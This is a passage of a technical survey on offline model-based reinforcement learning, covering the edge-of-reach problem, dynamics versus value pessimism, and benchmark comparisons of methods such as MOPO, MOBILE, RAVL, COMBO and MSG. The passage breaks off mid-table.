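In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the real simulator, and performance collapsed on most of the datasets they tried. If model error were the only danger in offline model-based training, a perfect model would need no penalty, and a policy trained in it should do at least as well as one trained in a learned model.

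### Training in the real simulator

The experiment used a perfect dynamics model but changed nothing else, so rollouts were still short and started from recorded states. Without model error, the networks don't disagree, so every penalty based on model uncertainty becomes zero. (MOPO's penalty becomes zero only because D4RL's robots also move deterministically.) Methods that differ only in their penalty are then identical, so a single run represents all of them.

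The table compares D4RL scores under the true dynamics with scores using a learned model from MOBILE, a strong 2023 method. MOBILE penalises differences between the update targets that the ensemble members produce.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | No penalty left, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
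| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

The average falls from 96.7 to 38.5. Five of the nine scores drop below 20, and the standard deviation of 32.2 on Hopper medium-replay suggests that some runs succeeded while others failed. Scores on HalfCheetah fall much less, for reasons that remain unclear.

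Sims and colleagues also moved gradually from the learned model to the true one on Walker2d medium-expert, by averaging the learned model's next states and rewards with the true ones. If every network's prediction moves nine tenths of the way to the truth, its error and the ensemble's disagreement both shrink to a tenth of their original size. MOPO's performance collapsed as the model became more accurate, even though they tried penalty weights from 1 to 200 for the intermediate models.

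The collapse is consistent with MOPO's theorem. With a perfect model and no penalty, the policy with the highest return in the model is also the best in the real environment. But the theorem assumes that training finds this policy, and it applies to returns over full-length rollouts, whereas MOPO's D4RL rollouts last at most five steps.

### States that rollouts reach too late

A rollout of k steps passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_k and produces k transitions. For each transition, the algorithm updates the Q-function at the starting state, using a target that includes the Q-function's estimate at the ending state. The last state, s_k, therefore contributes to a target but receives no update from that rollout. This does no harm if other rollouts reach the same state at an earlier step, but some states can only be reached at the last step.

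Take a chain of four states, A, B, C and D, with rollouts of k = 2 steps. The dataset contains only A and B, so every rollout starts in one of them. At each step the agent can stay or move to the next state, and it cannot leave D. Staying in A, B or C gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. With γ = 0.9, staying forever in A, B or C is worth 10, and D is worth 0.

| Rollout that moves on at every step | States that it updates | State that it uses only in a target |
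|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | A, B | C |
| B → C → D | B, C | D |

The rollout from A ends in C, but the rollout from B passes through C after one step, so C gets updated. D never gets updated, because no two-step rollout can reach it before the last step.

Suppose the Q-function starts with a value of 20 for D. Moving on from C then appears to be worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, more than the 10 for staying. The error passes back to B, where moving on appears to be worth 16.2, and to A, where it appears to be worth 14.6. The policy learns to walk to D from every state and earns nothing there, although the model predicted every transition and reward correctly.

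Three-step rollouts would remove the problem. The rollout from B would include a step taken in D, with a reward of 0 and a target of 0.9 × 20 = 18. Repeated updates would lower D's value to 16.2, then 14.6, and eventually toward 0. An online learner corrects the error in the same way, because it reaches D, keeps acting there and observes the rewards.

Sims and colleagues call a state like D edge-of-reach. For a deterministic transition rule and a given distribution of starting states, let ρ_{t,π}(s) be the probability density of being in state s after t steps of policy π. A state s is edge-of-reach for rollout length k if

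- ρ_{k,π}(s) > 0 for at least one policy π, and
- ρ_{t,π}(s) = 0 for every policy π and every t from 0 to k − 1.

The published definition starts the second condition at t = 1, but the condition should also include t = 0, since starting states receive updates too. If transitions are random, almost any state may have a small chance of appearing early, so Sims and colleagues replace "equal to 0" with "below a small ε".

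In a continuous environment such as Hopper, exact states almost never recur, so the definition, read literally, would include every state that a one-step rollout reaches outside the dataset. In practice, it matters whether the Q-function trains on states similar enough for its estimate to generalize.

### How the error grows

An error of ε in the value of s_k adds at most γ^(k−t) · ε to the error at step t of the rollout. With γ = 0.99 and k = 5, about 95% of it can reach the starting state. In the four-state chain, where the Q-function is a table with separate entries, the error is limited because D's value stays at 20. On D4RL, however, Sims and colleagues observed Q-values that grew exponentially to more than 10¹⁰.

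This growth depends on the Q-function being a neural network. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that values at edge-of-reach states can drift without any direct update, because the network uses the same parameters for all states. Suppose the network extrapolates an upward trend, so that its value for D is always 1.05 times its value for C. Each update of C then multiplies C's value by about 0.99 × 1.05 ≈ 1.04, which raises D's value again. After about 475 updates, C's value is 100 million times as large.

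The errors tend upwards because the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate. In an edge-of-reach state, that estimate is usually too high, as in the earlier example of 100 actions, and no rollout tests the action. The policy then changes to visit such states more often, so a growing share of the targets contains inflated values.

### Is model error really not the cause?

The first piece of evidence is the average reward per step, which Sims and colleagues recorded while running the basic training loop in a learned model with no penalty.

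| Dataset | Reward in the learned model | Reward under the true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

With γ = 0.99, a Q-value of 10¹⁰ would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step. The recorded rewards stayed below 10, so any policy's return must be below 1,000, however badly the model predicts the next states. The explosion must therefore come from the value estimates. A user who has only the dataset can make the same comparison, since it needs just the Q-values, the discount factor and the largest plausible reward.

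However, model errors may still be harmful, because this argument only concerns Q-values outside the range that rewards could produce. Once the values stop exploding, a policy could exploit the model within that range. The rewards are also unlikely to become inaccurate in rollouts of a few steps from recorded states.

The second piece of evidence comes from a simple environment where Sims and colleagues could correct the suspected cause directly. The state is a point in the plane, and each action moves it by a chosen amount. Rollouts start in a square around the origin and last 10 steps, while a full episode lasts 30. The algorithm trains on the true dynamics, so there is no model error.

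Performance improved for about 25 epochs of training. The policy then began moving towards states and actions it had never tried, and after about 160 epochs it was reaching edge-of-reach states. From then on, the Q-values grew without limit. The final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward.

The researchers then repeated the run but inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states. This changed 0.4% of the states during training and restored learning completely.

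The intervention is strong evidence about cause, but only for a two-dimensional problem where the edge-of-reach states are easy to identify. The evidence for D4RL is less direct, consisting of the collapse under true dynamics, the implausible Q-values, and the success of a remedy aimed at the value estimates.

### A remedy that targets the values

The remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), drops the penalty on model uncertainty and trains an ensemble of Q-functions instead, usually ten. Each one learns from the lowest estimate in the ensemble:

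target = r + γ · min over i of Q_i(s′, a′)

where a′ is the policy's action in s′. In states that rollouts visit early, all the Q-functions train on similar targets and should roughly agree, so taking the minimum changes little. In edge-of-reach states, nothing makes them agree. If three Q-functions value D in the chain at 20, 4 and −6, the target for moving on from C is 0.9 × (−6) = −5.4, and the policy stays in C. RAVL also includes a term that encourages the Q-functions to differ, which it takes from EDAC, a method without a dynamics model.

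In the simple environment, the Q-functions varied much more in edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL learned about as well as the version with corrected values. On D4RL, RAVL's performance no longer collapsed under the true dynamics.

| Dataset | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 102.1 | 109.3 |
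| Hopper medium | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.5 | 103.5 |

The averages are 93.8 with a learned model and 96.0 with the true dynamics. Removing all model error gained only about two points, which suggests that the learned models were already accurate enough for these tasks. RAVL used one-step rollouts on the Hopper and Walker2d datasets in the table, so even the shortest rollouts can work if something restrains the value estimates.

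With learned models, RAVL nearly matched MOBILE, the best penalty method of the time, without explicitly penalizing model uncertainty. It averaged 77.3 over 12 D4RL datasets, including the three random ones, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE.

The comparison under true dynamics somewhat favours RAVL, because Sims and colleagues retuned the strength of its diversity term for the true dynamics on each dataset, while the penalty methods had no penalty left to tune. Retuning could explain a difference of a few points, but probably not the one between 7.7 and 103.5 on Walker2d medium-expert.

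A user who knew that the model was perfect would lengthen the rollouts, and training on full episodes would amount to online learning. The failure comes from combining an accurate model with a rollout length chosen for an inaccurate one. But a user with only the dataset doesn't know how accurate the model is over long rollouts and can't test different lengths in the real environment. A better model could then make the policy worse without the uncertainty penalty indicating a problem.

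### Do penalties work for a different reason?

If edge-of-reach states cause the collapse, the success of MOPO and MOBILE with learned models needs another explanation. Sims and colleagues propose that the penalties work mostly by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where model uncertainty also tends to be higher, so a penalty meant for model errors also discourages the policy from visiting states with untrained values.

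The chain shows how this could happen. When D's value is wrongly estimated at 20, moving on from C looks 8 points better than staying. A penalty of 10 on that step makes staying look better, even if the model predicts the step correctly. If a better model reduces the penalty to 5, the policy moves to D again. The larger penalty had been compensating for an error in the Q-function, which the better dynamics model did not correct.

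Sims and colleagues tested the idea on D4RL by comparing MOPO's penalty with the variance of RAVL's Q-functions. The linear correlations were 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. These are modest, since one quantity accounts for 7% to 24% of the variation in the other. They make the explanation plausible but don't show how much of MOPO's benefit it accounts for. A sharper test would be to correct the values at edge-of-reach states on D4RL and then measure how much benefit the penalty still adds.

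This would also explain why penalising the true model error did slightly worse than MOPO's own penalty on halfcheetah-jump, since the true error needn't be high in states with untrained values. But the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Sims and colleagues describe model error as a separate problem that could matter more outside the main benchmarks, where the models are highly accurate. Their experiments on V-D4RL, an image-based benchmark, support this. RAVL worked better there with a disagreement penalty than without one, so the version they reported is pessimistic about both the model and the values. It averaged 37.6, compared with 35.5 for the method it was based on. The gains were on the medium, medium-expert and random datasets, and it did worse on both medium-replay datasets.

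### Does the argument cover MOReL?

Sims and colleagues list MOReL among the methods whose penalty disappears under the true dynamics, and present their results as a failure of all such methods. Their conclusion holds for MOReL's penalty but not for the full method as Kidambi and colleagues published it, because its training loop is different. Its rollouts ran for up to 400 steps on the D4RL robots (Ni and colleagues give a maximum of 500), and it trained the policy with a policy-gradient method, which judges actions mainly by the rewards that follow them in the rollout.

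Both differences weaken the mechanism. Even if an estimated value replaced the rewards after the last step, an error in it would be multiplied by γ^400, which is about 0.018 with γ = 0.99. Less than 2% of the error could therefore reach the starting state, compared with 95% for five-step rollouts. A halted rollout uses no estimate of the next state's value. Under the true dynamics, rollouts would never halt, and training would closely resemble online learning with episodes of up to 400 steps. The edge-of-reach argument gives no reason to expect a collapse in this case, which the experiments did not test.

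Later versions of MOReL may be more vulnerable to this failure. For example, the version by Jackson and colleagues combines the halt rule with bootstrapped Q-values. With an accurate model, halts would become rare, and short rollouts would leave the same values untrained as in MOPO.

MOReL's experiments also contain evidence of model exploitation that edge-of-reach states can't easily explain. On Hopper without halts, the policy's return in the model was 846 higher than its real return. The return in the model is a sum of rewards along simulated rollouts, so an inflated Q-function could not have produced the gap. The same applies to the legged robot in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, which failed outside the model when the penalty was weak.

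### Evidence from later work

Ni and colleagues found the same kind of failure with learned models. Their method uses no uncertainty penalty but stops a rollout when model disagreement exceeds a threshold. When the threshold was the highest disagreement in the dataset, rollouts often lasted hundreds of steps and performance was best on almost all datasets. Lowering it to the 99th percentile of disagreement reduced scores to 5 or below on 6 datasets, and lowering it to the 90th percentile did so on 16. In these failures, the estimated Q-values far exceeded the policies' actual returns.

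Lowering the threshold hurt performance, even though it keeps rollouts closer to the data, where the model should be more accurate. This suggests that model error was not the main problem, and is what one would expect if shorter rollouts make training depend more on untrained values. Ni and colleagues also extended the error formula to policies that remember past states, and showed that the contribution from the last state shrinks by a factor of γ for each extra step.

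Their results also suggest that penalties can still help. Adding one to the long rollouts raised the score on Hopper medium from 54.2 to 105.8, although the best setting changed the average over 12 D4RL datasets by only 0.3 points. Long rollouts already reduce the influence of the last state's value, so the gain on Hopper medium may come from limiting model errors, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

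*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) likewise treats rollout length as a trade-off between bias from repeated bootstrapping and accumulated model error. The bootstrapping bias is broader than the edge-of-reach problem because it can make values wrong even in states that receive many updates. An uncertainty penalty accounts only for model error, so the values at the end of a rollout can be wrong even when the penalty is low.

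## How does pessimism about the value function differ?

Dynamics pessimism, as in MOReL and MOPO, estimates how far the predicted next state may be from the true one and changes the transitions or rewards before the Q-function learns from them. Value pessimism lowers the Q-function's own estimates for state-action pairs where the data give little support for the predicted future reward. The two methods can penalize different state-action pairs, because the next state may be hard to predict even when the future reward is clear, or vice versa.

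### A cable and a fall

Suppose a walking robot drags a loose cable. Its state has two coordinates, the position of the cable's end and the tilt of the body. The cable does not affect the reward. The robot earns 1 per step while upright, so with γ = 0.99 an upright state is worth 100. If the tilt exceeds 0.20, the robot falls and earns nothing more. Four dynamics models predict the results of two actions.

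| | Turn | Lean forward |
|---|---|---|
| predicted cable positions | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| predicted tilts | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.18, 0.19, 0.19, 0.21 |
| largest disagreement | 3.00 | 0.03 |
| resulting targets for the Q-function | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 1 |

With a threshold of 0.30, MOReL halts after the harmless turn and continues after the risky lean. A penalty proportional to disagreement is 100 times as large for the turn as for the lean, for any weight λ. Dividing each coordinate by its typical variation would narrow the gap, but it would still treat a change in tilt from 0.19 to 0.21 the same as a less important change from 0.10 to 0.12. The targets rank the two actions correctly. An algorithm that uses only the lowest target for each action assigns the turn a value of 100 and the lean a value of 1.

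A penalty based on the value gap G would also be correct here, but MOPO's bound on G leaves out the value function, so it has to allow for the possibility that the cable matters.

However, the targets depend on the Q-function being accurate. If it wrongly values a fallen robot at 100, all four targets for the lean are 100 and the warning disappears. This is the main argument for applying caution to the dynamics model instead. The model learns from recorded next states, so a user can measure its one-step error on held-out transitions, but the dataset contains no correct Q-values for a new policy, and bootstrapping can only compare one estimate with another. A measure of uncertainty about the next state also doesn't depend on the reward, so it still applies if the user changes the task.

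### Lowering values outside the data

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) uses no dynamics model and doesn't estimate uncertainty. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the Q-function to minimise

α · (E[Q(s, a_π)] − E[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

Here s and a come from the dataset, a_π is an action the current policy would choose in s, and the target is the usual r + γQ(s′, a′). The squared term is ordinary value learning. The term with α lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises the values of the recorded ones.

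If the Q-function is a table with a separate entry for each pair, the solution is

Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1)

where π is the current policy and π_β the behaviour policy. Suppose that in some state the behaviour policy chose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and the new policy chooses each half the time. CQL then lowers B's value by α · (0.5/0.1 − 1) = 4α and raises A's by 0.44α. Averaged over the new policy's actions, the value falls by about 1.8α. This average reduction is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

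Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the policy's average estimated value at each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. Individual estimates, such as A's here, may still be too high. Without the term that raises the values of recorded actions, every individual estimate is a lower bound, but a looser one.

The α that the proof requires shrinks as data accumulate, but for a fixed α the penalty depends only on the relative frequencies of the actions. At the same relative frequencies, CQL lowers the estimated value of B by 4α whether the dataset holds ten trials of B or 100,000. The penalty therefore reflects how much the policy differs from the behaviour policy, even where the consequences of differing are well known.

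*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates the drawback of this pessimism with Walker2d and HalfCheetah datasets that mix random and expert behaviour. CQL's performance falls as the share of random data rises. Staying close to the recorded behaviour helps less when most of it is random, although the smaller share of expert data could also explain part of the decline.

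### Lowering values in model rollouts

COMBO extends CQL to rollouts from a dynamics model. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, whose first author also led the work on MOPO, train the Q-function to minimise

β · (E_rollout[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_mix[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

The first average covers pairs that the policy visits in the model, the second covers recorded pairs, and the mixture contains a fraction f of real transitions. No uncertainty estimate appears anywhere. For a table of values, the solution is

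Q(s, a) = target − β · (ρ − d) / (f·d + (1 − f)·ρ)

where ρ is the pair's share of the rollouts and d its share of the dataset, if the rollouts in the mixture also come from the current policy.

A pair that appears only in rollouts has d = 0, so its value drops by β/(1 − f), or 2β when f = 0.5. The reduction is the same whether the model predicts the pair's outcome perfectly or badly. If neither the turn nor the lean were in the dataset, COMBO would lower both values by the same amount. CQL and COMBO therefore don't weigh errors by their consequences, although many arguments for value pessimism assume that such methods do. With neural networks the reductions are less uniform, because changing one pair's value also changes the values of nearby pairs.

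A practical advantage of COMBO is that users can choose its settings without the real environment. Yu, Kumar and colleagues pick the setting with the lowest difference between the average Q-value in rollouts and in the data. The 2020 experiments with MOReL and MOPO relied on real returns instead.

### Why COMBO avoids uncertainty estimates

Yu, Kumar and colleagues argued that uncertainty estimates are unreliable when the policy has to go well beyond the data. They tested this on halfcheetah-jump and ant-angle, the two MOPO tasks that reward behaviour missing from the data. They rescaled the model's true error and MOPO's predicted standard deviation to between 0 and 1 and fitted a straight line relating the two, but the fit was poor on both tasks.

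They also added a task in which a robot arm must close a door. The data come from policies trained to open it, with rewards relabelled for closing. The table gives average returns for the first two tasks and success rates for the third.

| Method | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle | Closing a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMBO | 5,309 | 2,777 | 98.3% |
| MOPO | 4,017 | 2,531 | 65.8% |
| MOReL | 3,229 | 2,660 | 42.9% |
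| CQL | 741 | 2,473 | 36.7% |

The results support COMBO more strongly than they support the idea that poor uncertainty estimates explain its lead. On halfcheetah-jump, MOPO did no better when it penalised the model's true error instead of its usual estimate, so poor estimates are unlikely to account for COMBO's lead on that task. Lowering the Q-values directly may correct errors unrelated to the model. A linear fit is also a demanding test, since a signal can rank errors well without being proportional to them. The test also didn't include MOReL's disagreement.

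On halfcheetah-jump, all three model-based methods exceed the return of the best recorded episode (1,809), while CQL achieves less than half of it. A dynamics model that generalises can predict the results of jumps that no recorded episode contains, whereas CQL learns only from the recorded transitions.

In image-based tasks, COMBO and LOMPO, which penalises the model's uncertainty, performed similarly on a simulated walking robot, averaging 66.1 and 65.4 over four datasets. They differed most clearly on a door-opening task with only expert data, where COMBO succeeded 96.7% of the time and LOMPO never did. These results use three seeds.

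### Lower bounds from several Q-functions

An ensemble of Q-functions can estimate uncertainty about value, just as an ensemble of dynamics models estimates uncertainty about the next state. SAC-N, an offline version of soft actor-critic, trains N Q-functions and uses the lowest estimate in the target, as RAVL does, plus a small bonus for varied actions. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that taking the minimum limits how far overestimates from unfamiliar actions spread. The minimum lowers the value estimate more when the Q-functions differ more, so an action that is rare in the data is penalized little if the Q-functions agree on its value.

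The minimum becomes more cautious only slowly as N grows. If the estimates have a Gaussian spread with standard deviation σ, the lowest of 10 is on average about 1.5σ below the mean and the lowest of 500 about 3.0σ below, so using fifty times as many Q-functions only doubles the caution. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021), SAC-N needed 200 to 500 Q-functions on Hopper. The paper's improved method, EDAC, increases σ instead of N by adding a diversity term, which RAVL later borrowed. EDAC needed fewer than 50 Q-functions and scored slightly higher.

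In SAC-N and EDAC, every Q-function trains towards the same pessimistic target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that sharing a target can make values too high. Its theory covers extremely wide neural networks, whose training can be described exactly, and uses the mean minus the standard deviation instead of the minimum. The error at one state-action pair passes to others with weights that depend on how the network generalises, and some of those weights can be negative.

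Suppose the error in a pair's value is the sum of one error with standard deviation 1 and −0.8 times another, independent error with standard deviation 2. A shared target subtracts the standard deviations before training combines them, so the total penalty is 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. A negative penalty raises the value. The alternative is to give each Q-function its own target,

target_i = r + γ · Q_i(s′, a′)

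and compute the standard deviation only at the end. The penalty is then √(1² + (0.8 × 2)²), or about 1.9. A standard deviation can't be negative, so independent targets never turn the penalty into a bonus.

Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with linear models and small random datasets to test how easily the problem arises. After excluding the simulations in which training could diverge, they found 221 in which a shared target raised at least one value.

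Their own method, MSG, uses independent targets. They tested it on D4RL's AntMaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze and receives a reward only near the goal. The comparison includes IQL, which learns values from recorded actions alone. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Large maze, "play" data | Large maze, "diverse" data |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| IQL | 39.6 | 47.5 |
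| MSG, 4 Q-functions | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| MSG, 64 Q-functions | 72.6 | 71.4 |

Versions with shared targets failed completely on the harder mazes with both 4 and 64 Q-functions, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the version using a shared minimum matched MSG with 4 Q-functions, but with 64 its performance dropped sharply on 7 of 12 datasets. Sharing a target doesn't always cause failure, since EDAC does well on those robots.

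Training 64 independent networks ran at about a ninth of the speed of training one. Ensembles that share most of their parameters need less compute, but they were unreliable in the mazes. MSG also benefited from a CQL-style term when the data came only from experts, and on Hopper and Walker2d, where small deviations can have large effects. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that an ensemble can't accurately estimate the value of bad actions if the data contain none.

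### Measuring model disagreement in units of value

MOBILE combines the two approaches. Each dynamics model predicts a next state, the Q-function turns each prediction into a target, and MOBILE penalises the spread of these targets. In simplified form,

target = r + γQ(s′, a′) − λ · SD over i of [r + γQ(s′_i, a′_i)]

where s′_i is model i's prediction and SD is the standard deviation. In the cable example, the spread is 0 for the turn and about 43 for the lean, so only the risky action receives a penalty. MOBILE still depends on both of its parts. If the Q-function is wrong about falls, the spread can vanish, and if the models agree, the penalty vanishes even where the Q-function is untrained.

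There is theoretical support for this kind of penalty in environments small enough to count visits. He describes VI-LCB, which subtracts a penalty b(s, a) from the reward when it updates the values. In one version, the main part of b is proportional to

√(Var[V(s′)] / N(s, a))

where N(s, a) is the number of recorded visits to the pair and the variance is over the next states in the estimated model. Uncertainty about the cable contributes nothing to this part, because it doesn't change V. A smaller part doesn't depend on the variance and shrinks faster as visits accumulate. This version needs essentially the least data that any method could need in the worst case. The proof relies on visit counts, which aren't available for a robot with continuous states.

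### Training the model to lower the value

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, make the dynamics model an opponent of the policy. The policy learns to raise its return in the model, while the model learns to lower it without contradicting the data. As He gives it, the model minimises

λ · V(π) − E[log P̂(s′, r | s, a)]

where V(π) is the policy's value in the model and the second term measures the fit to recorded transitions. In the cable example, changing the predicted cable position doesn't lower the value, so this pressure doesn't affect it. Moving the predicted tilt from 0.19 to 0.21 lowers the value a great deal.

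Falsely predicting a fall worsens the model's fit at recorded state-action pairs. The fit term has no direct effect at other pairs, so the model could predict a fall after every unfamiliar action. Whether it does depends on the strength of the opposing term and on how the network generalises from recorded pairs. The RAMBO paper also argues that COMBO's value reductions create local peaks in the Q-function where a policy can get stuck, and that an adversarial model is less likely to create them.

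ARMOR, another adversarial method in He's survey, compares the learned policy with a reference policy, such as the controller already in use. Its model minimises the learned policy's return minus the reference's. Predicting a disaster that lowers both returns equally doesn't change this difference, so the learned policy isn't penalised for entering unfamiliar regions that the reference also visits.

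### Giving low outcomes more weight

LEQ (2024) trains the Q-function on model rollouts but gives more weight to bad outcomes. It uses an expectile, the value v that minimises the average of

w · (y − v)², where w = τ if the outcome y is above v, and w = 1 − τ if it is below

With τ = 0.5, v is the mean. The lean's targets are 100, 100, 100 and 1, so its v is about 75. With τ = 0.1, outcomes below v count nine times as much as those above it, and v falls to about 26. The value of the turn stays at 100 for any τ. LEQ applies this calculation to a weighted average of returns over different numbers of rollout steps, which reduces its dependence on any single bootstrapped estimate.

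A low expectile doesn't distinguish ignorance from randomness. If the lean actually makes the robot fall a quarter of the time, the lean's value stays at about 26 no matter how much data the user collects, although the correct average is 75.

*UNIQ* varies the expectile from state to state. It starts from IQL, which fits a high expectile, such as 0.9, to the values of recorded actions and so estimates what a good recorded action is worth without evaluating unseen ones. UNIQ lowers the expectile where an ensemble of value functions disagrees:

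τ(s) = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min) · sigmoid(−β · (σ(s)/q − 1))

Here σ(s) is the ensemble's spread, and q is a high percentile of the gap between value estimates and their bootstrapped targets on held-out data. When σ(s) equals q, the expectile is halfway between its limits. UNIQ also subtracts κ · σ from the values in its targets. Dividing by q puts different tasks on a common scale but guarantees nothing about an individual state. Errors shared by all the value functions may not show up in σ(s).

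UNIQ averaged 85.2 over nine D4RL datasets, compared with IQL's 81.6, and scored higher on all nine. The evidence for its mechanism is weaker. In a one-seed test on four datasets, the full method averaged 59.4, and setting κ to 0 everywhere lowered the average only to 57.7. In the same test, the full method scored 59.3 on Hopper medium-replay, compared with 101.6 in the main results. If that run were one of the three behind the main average, the other two would have to average about 123, well above any other Hopper score in the paper. The two Hopper scores probably come from different measurements, such as the final policy and the best one during training.

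### Using values to improve the model

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VIPO*, use value estimates to make the model more accurate instead of more cautious. They estimate the behaviour policy's value function once from the recorded transitions (V_data) and once from the model's predictions (V_model). If the model were accurate and the data plentiful, the two would agree. VIPO therefore adds the squared difference to the usual loss for training the model:

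loss = −E[log P̂(s′, r | s, a)] + λ · E[(V_data(s) − V_model(s))²]

An error in the tilt can increase this loss by changing the value, whereas an error in the cable's position adds nothing to the new term. But both value functions describe the behaviour policy, so the comparison doesn't directly test the model on actions that only the new policy would take.

On held-out transitions, VIPO reduced the average squared prediction error over 12 D4RL datasets from 0.173 to 0.121, with HalfCheetah medium accounting for more than half of the improvement. Chen and colleagues also removed increasing amounts of Walker2d data around 1,000 chosen state-action pairs and retrained the models. As they removed more data, the predicted standard deviation that MOPO uses as its penalty rose steadily for models trained with VIPO but hardly changed for ordinary models. This is a serious weakness in MOPO's signal,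 but the test didn't include disagreement between the models' mean predictions, which is a more natural measure of missing data.

### What the benchmarks show

Chen and colleagues also compare methods on D4RL and on NeoRL, a benchmark with low-, medium- and high-quality datasets for the same three robots. The table gives average scores.

| Method | Source of caution | D4RL, 12 datasets | NeoRL, 9 datasets |
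|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | lower values for unrecorded actions | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| MOReL | halt where models disagree | 64.4 | not reported |
| COMBO | lower values in rollouts | 66.8 | not reported |
| RAMBO | adversarial model | 67.7 | not reported |
| MOPO | predicted standard deviation | 70.3 | 28.5 |
| MOBILE | spread of targets | 80.0 | 60.7 |
| MOPO with VIPO's model | as MOPO | 74.4 | not reported |
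| MOBILE with VIPO's model | as MOBILE | 83.6 | 73.3 |

The D4RL column mixes results from different years. The MOReL and COMBO scores match those in COMBO's 2021 paper, where COMBO had the highest score on 9 of 12 datasets and MOPO averaged only 36.7. MOPO's 70.3 comes from MOBILE's developers, who retrained it on a newer version of the datasets. With that score, COMBO goes from 30 points ahead of MOPO to 3.5 behind, so the 2021 table is poor evidence that lowering values works better than penalising uncertainty.

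MOPO beats CQL by about 9 points on D4RL but loses to it by almost 28 on NeoRL. Most of the NeoRL deficit comes from Hopper and Walker2d. On Hopper, MOPO scores 6.2, 1.0 and 11.5 on the three datasets, compared with 16.0, 64.5 and 76.6 for CQL. On HalfCheetah, where falling doesn't end the episode, MOPO scores higher on two of the three datasets. A signal that misses small errors in predicting falls would produce this pattern, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

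MOBILE has a higher average than both on each benchmark, which supports measuring model disagreement in units of value. The comparisons with VIPO are the best controlled in the table because they change the model but keep the policy training method. They suggest that a better model helps even when a method already accounts for uncertainty, especially on NeoRL.

Methods without a dynamics model remain competitive on D4RL. With the three random datasets left out, EDAC averages 92.9 in *UNIQ*'s comparison, close to RAVL's 93.8 and MOBILE's 96.7 in the previous chapter. Separate teams tuned these methods, so differences of a few points don't establish a ranking. *UNIQ* also estimates that EDAC's ensemble needs roughly ten times as much memory as its own method.

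MOBILE scored 0 on all six AntMaze datasets that Chen and colleagues report, while LEQ averaged 61.0. They point out that small model errors can compound over the long route to the goal. The penalties may also contribute, because a small deduction at each of several hundred steps can outweigh a single reward at the end. Replacing LEQ's model with VIPO's raised the average to 64.9, although the score on one of the two largest mazes fell from 55.8 to 26.5.

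The best level of caution also depends on where the policy will be used. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* trains a set of policies that balance predicted return against model uncertainty in different ways, then continues training them in a real environment. The policy that minimised uncertainty did best when the task stayed the same, but the policy that maximised predicted return did best when the dynamics and rewards changed. The same reversal appeared in four further controlled settings. Unlike a policy trained purely offline, these policies could correct their mistakes with new data.

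## Can disagreement limit rollouts without making the policy pessimistic?

A program can stop a rollout where the models disagree without teaching the policy to avoid that region. Whether the policy learns to avoid it depends on the value the program assigns to the state where the rollout stops.

### Three ways to stop

Suppose disagreement crosses the threshold on the third step of a rollout. Halting, as in MOReL, sends the policy to an artificial state with a penalty at every later step. Terminating treats the episode as over, so all future reward is zero. Truncating stops the rollout but still uses the Q-function's estimate of future reward.

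Let γ = 0.9, and suppose that the policy would earn a reward of 1 per step forever in the real environment. The three simulated rewards have a discounted sum of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and the value of whatever follows is multiplied by 0.9³ = 0.729. The last column repeats the calculation for a task in which every step has a reward of −1. The halt penalty is 1 per step, and the Q-function is accurate.

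| Rule | Each step earns 1 | Each step costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| halt | 2.71 − 7.29 = −4.58 | −2.71 − 7.29 = −10 |
| terminate | 2.71 | −2.71 |
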